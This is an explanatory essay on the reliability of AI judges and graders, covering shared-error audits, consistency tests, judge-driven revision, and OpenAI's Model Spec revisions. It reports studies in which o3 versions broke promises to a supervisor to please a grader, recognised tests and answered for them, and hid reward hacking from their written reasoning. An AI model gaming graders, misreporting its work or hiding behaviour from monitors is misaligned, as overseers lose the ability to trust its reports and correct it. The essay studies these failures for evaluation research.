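An agent might generate the claim that a task is low-risk, then call a "risk expert" tool that is itself a language model. If the tool returns the same judgment, the system records it as an observation and counts the claim as confirmed, although nobody has examined the task. A more capable expert tool wouldn't solve the problem, because its output would still be a claim. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that a system could avoid their assumptions. They recommend labeling each tool by type and never counting a language model's output as an observation.

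The paper offers no data, and its conclusion follows largely from its definition of support. Two outputs can be the same kind of thing without depending on each other. A scientist's article and a referee's report are both human opinions, yet the referee can catch a mistake. In the example with 1,000 questions, the judge's approval was informative before training, because 70% of all the answers were right, compared with 630 of the 720 it approved (87.5%). The judge didn't need new observations for this. It only had to approve right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

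Romanchuk and Bondar still have a point, because the 87.5% figure depends on how often the judge approves wrong answers, and measuring that requires answers from another source. The figure also changes during training. Once the model had learned to sound confident, only 630 of the 810 approved answers (78%) were right, so even a developer who had checked the judge carefully before training would now trust it too much.

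### Judges that make the same mistakes

The more an AI judge shares the errors of the model it grades, the less evidence it adds. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges favored text familiar to them and the outputs of related models, including models trained on the judges' own outputs.

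Kuai and colleagues developed a way to detect such dependence from the outside and tried it on 18 models from six families. They looked at wrong answers, because independent models will often agree on the right one. For each pair of models, they estimated how often each should fail on questions of a given difficulty, and compared the number of joint failures with the number expected if the models were independent. If two models each fail on 10% of the easy questions, independent failures should coincide on 1% of them. If both fail on the same 6%, they probably share a weakness. The researchers gave easy questions more weight, since joint failures on hard ones are less surprising.

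They also checked whether two models that failed had chosen the same wrong option. If nine wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, two failing models will match by chance 11% of the time. If one of the nine attracts 80% of failures, the models will match almost two-thirds of the time, so a match means much less.

Judges that shared more errors with a model also tended to approve too many of its wrong answers. The correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on separate questions from the same benchmark, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a math benchmark. The researchers then gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the model under test or with one another. The weighted panel was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

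This is good evidence against the view that all AI judging is equally circular, because some judges were measurably more independent than others. But the method needs questions with known answers, and nobody has an answer key for tact or fairness. It would also miss an error common to all the models, much as an artifact that affects every aging clock would go unnoticed. The researchers estimated a question's difficulty from how many of the other models got it wrong, so if all 18 models made the same mistake on an easy question, the method would treat the question as very hard and give it no weight.

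### Testing judges without human labels

AI judges are usually tested against human choices. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to test them by their consistency instead. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare every pair of answers to a question twice, reversing the order the second time. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times, and its choices form a ranking, without cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

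Judging was harder when all six answers came from the same model, as they often do in training. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the most consistent of the 13 general models tested, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of these cases. Human judges did no better, and were inconsistent about a third of the time on complex tasks. Having an AI judge write its own grading criteria first reduced contradictions between the two orders in which answers were presented by 16%.

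However, a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always chose the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly. To show that consistency is a sign of quality, Feng and colleagues compared their results with two established benchmarks that have labeled answers, and found correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. So people can use the method without human labels, but the evidence that it works still depends on them. The correlations could also arise partly because more capable models do better on tests of every kind.

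### A system improved by its own judge

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more favorable example. Its system first splits a request into specific requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, writes four candidate solutions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judges which requirements each candidate meets and explains what is missing. The system keeps the better candidates, revises them using these comments, and repeats the process for three rounds.

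On DevAI, a set of software development tasks, the new system met 48.5% of the requirements before any revision and 61.9% after three rounds, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. On the hard part of an instruction-following test, the share of answers that met every constraint rose from 72% for the small model alone to 95%.

But the DevAI results look much worse when measured by completed tasks. The system fully solved one of the 55 tasks (1.8%), while the best rival solved three (5.5%). The system had solved two before the revisions began. These numbers are too small to show that revision did harm, but a user who needs a working program may care little that an unfinished one meets more of the requirements.

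On the other two benchmarks, the judge agent also gave the final marks. Average scores for reasoning, planning and similar abilities rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but high marks were to be expected because the system had kept the candidates that the same judge rated highly. The rise in chart scores from 46 to 60 out of 100 is stronger evidence because the judge compared each chart with a reference image.

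The approach works best where the requirements are easy to check, such as a chart having a title. Developers could also split tact into yes-or-no questions, but they would then need a way to find out whether an answer that passed them all was tactful.

### What models learn about their graders

Unlike a brain assessed by a brain-age program, a language model can learn what its graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one when the grader rewards what the developers intended.

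The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, then further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

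| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preferences made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The late version had also broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents.

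Across 14 coding tests, where the documents described harmless preferences such as single or double quotation marks, the researchers also found that later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set users against developers instead, the results changed comparatively little over training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply more responsive to any documents they learned from.

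These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that people used. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Still, the results are a serious problem for the last step of training from AI feedback. A reward-seeking model should do well in evaluations for the same reason it did well in training, so a high score can't distinguish it from a model that shares its developers' aims. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing bad behavior might only teach such a model where graders penalize that behavior.

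Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can miss actions aimed at the grader. In separate tests of two o3 versions, the models took such actions in 39% to 42% of cases but reasoned about graders in only 30% to 32%, so some of the actions must have come without any mention of a grader.

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, analyzes a small run in which training acted directly on the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures, which concern reward hacking (getting a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

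If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

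### When the standard is rewritten

Developers also revise the principles that judges apply. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency and act with care. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover.

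Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists more specific changes. OpenAI updated the rules on whose instructions take priority and added guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. It also changed some default behaviors and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. An earlier version of the Model Spec, which the company introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had sections on conversational tone and formatting such as bullet points.

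In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But even a modest revision can make scores hard to compare. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 200 of them about style. The old model passes 720 of the other 800 prompts and 120 of the style prompts, or 84% overall. A new model, trained without the style rules, passes 736 and 64, or 80% overall. If the developer drops the style prompts when it adopts the new text, the old model scores 90% and the new one 92%.

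| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84% | 90% |
| New model | 80% | 92% |

If the developer published each model's score under the standard of its time, adherence would appear to rise from 84% to 92%, but six of those eight points come from dropping the style prompts. The newer model scores two points higher than the older one under the new standard and four points lower under the old standard.

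As with aging clocks, developers can keep the results comparable by grading the old and new models' answers under both the old and new standards, using a single judge whose criteria haven't drifted. New guidance is harder to handle because the old prompts may not test it. If those prompts included no memories of past conversations, developers can't tell from the old answers how well the old model would have used them, and would have to run it again on new prompts.

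An AI judge may also lag behind changes to the text it applies. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. If one of those models served as the judge, it might apply the new text with habits learned under the old one.

### Following a text and choosing the right one

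Whether a model follows a written standard is largely a question of fact. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* describes how OpenAI tested adherence to an earlier version, using AI-generated and expert-reviewed prompts, scenarios of varying difficulty and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Such tests can be done well or badly, but they try to measure something that exists, the model's behavior when given certain prompts.

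Compliance is easier to judge for some rules than for others. Two graders will seldom disagree about whether an answer uses bullet points, but they may well disagree about whether it shows care, which the new Spec describes partly as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI has probably made adherence harder to measure by retiring style rules and emphasizing values, because this leaves more to the grader's interpretation. The change may still be worthwhile for the sake of better judgment.

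Examples in a written standard can leave an AI judge less room for interpretation if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations favor the same response. A model that went wrong whenever honesty conflicted with care would still score well on a test built from such examples.

Adherence scores can't show whether a written standard gives the right instructions. Maginative reports that an earlier revision of OpenAI's Spec reversed the company's approach to controversial subjects. Models had previously avoided them, but the revised Spec stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". A model that always declined to discuss abortion would have scored well before that change and badly after it, and both scores could have been accurate.

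To help with that decision, researchers could also study whether people understand an issue better after discussing it with a model, or ask the people affected whether they accept the rule. Someone would still have to decide how much a better-informed public matters compared with, say, the risk of swaying people's views. Using an AI judge to decide this would bring back the circularity, because its judgments of good conduct depend partly on training on texts like the one in question.

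### Evidence from outside the loop

Using judges from several companies protects against errors peculiar to one family of models, but less than the number of judges suggests, because companies train on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Having another model check the judges' work has similar limits. Silva and colleagues report that one such method improved precision by over 15% on a benchmark, but that another study found only modest reductions in the bias toward answers in a particular position.

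People can estimate how often the judge is wrong by grading a random sample of answers. In the example with 1,000 questions, experts who checked 100 of the trained model's answers would find about 70 right, give or take nine, while the judge approved 81%. That gap would be just large enough to show that the judge approves too many answers. Taking the sample after training is important because the judge's error rate may have changed.

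Larger samples are more precise but take longer to collect. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare answers, and the harder pairs took them 10.4 minutes each, so 1,000 such comparisons would take more than 170 hours. Averaging over several people reduces random inconsistency, but it doesn't help if they are all impressed by the same confidently stated mistakes.

Developers can also track what happens when people act on a model's answers, such as whether a program still works a month later or whether someone who took tax advice had to pay a penalty. These outcomes don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they take time to appear and are often difficult to trace to a single answer. They also cover only part of a standard of conduct, since no later event will prove that an answer was tactful.

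Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a good result, but they add little if they run the same judge on the same prompts, and they depend on the developer for access to unreleased information. In October 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

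Even with full access, a reward-seeking model may treat an outside evaluator as one more grader. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and chose the answer they thought the test favored. One way around this is to change a model's beliefs through further training, which requires access to the model itself. The experiment on promises used versions of o3 from partway through training, which Apollo Research could not have studied without OpenAI's cooperation.
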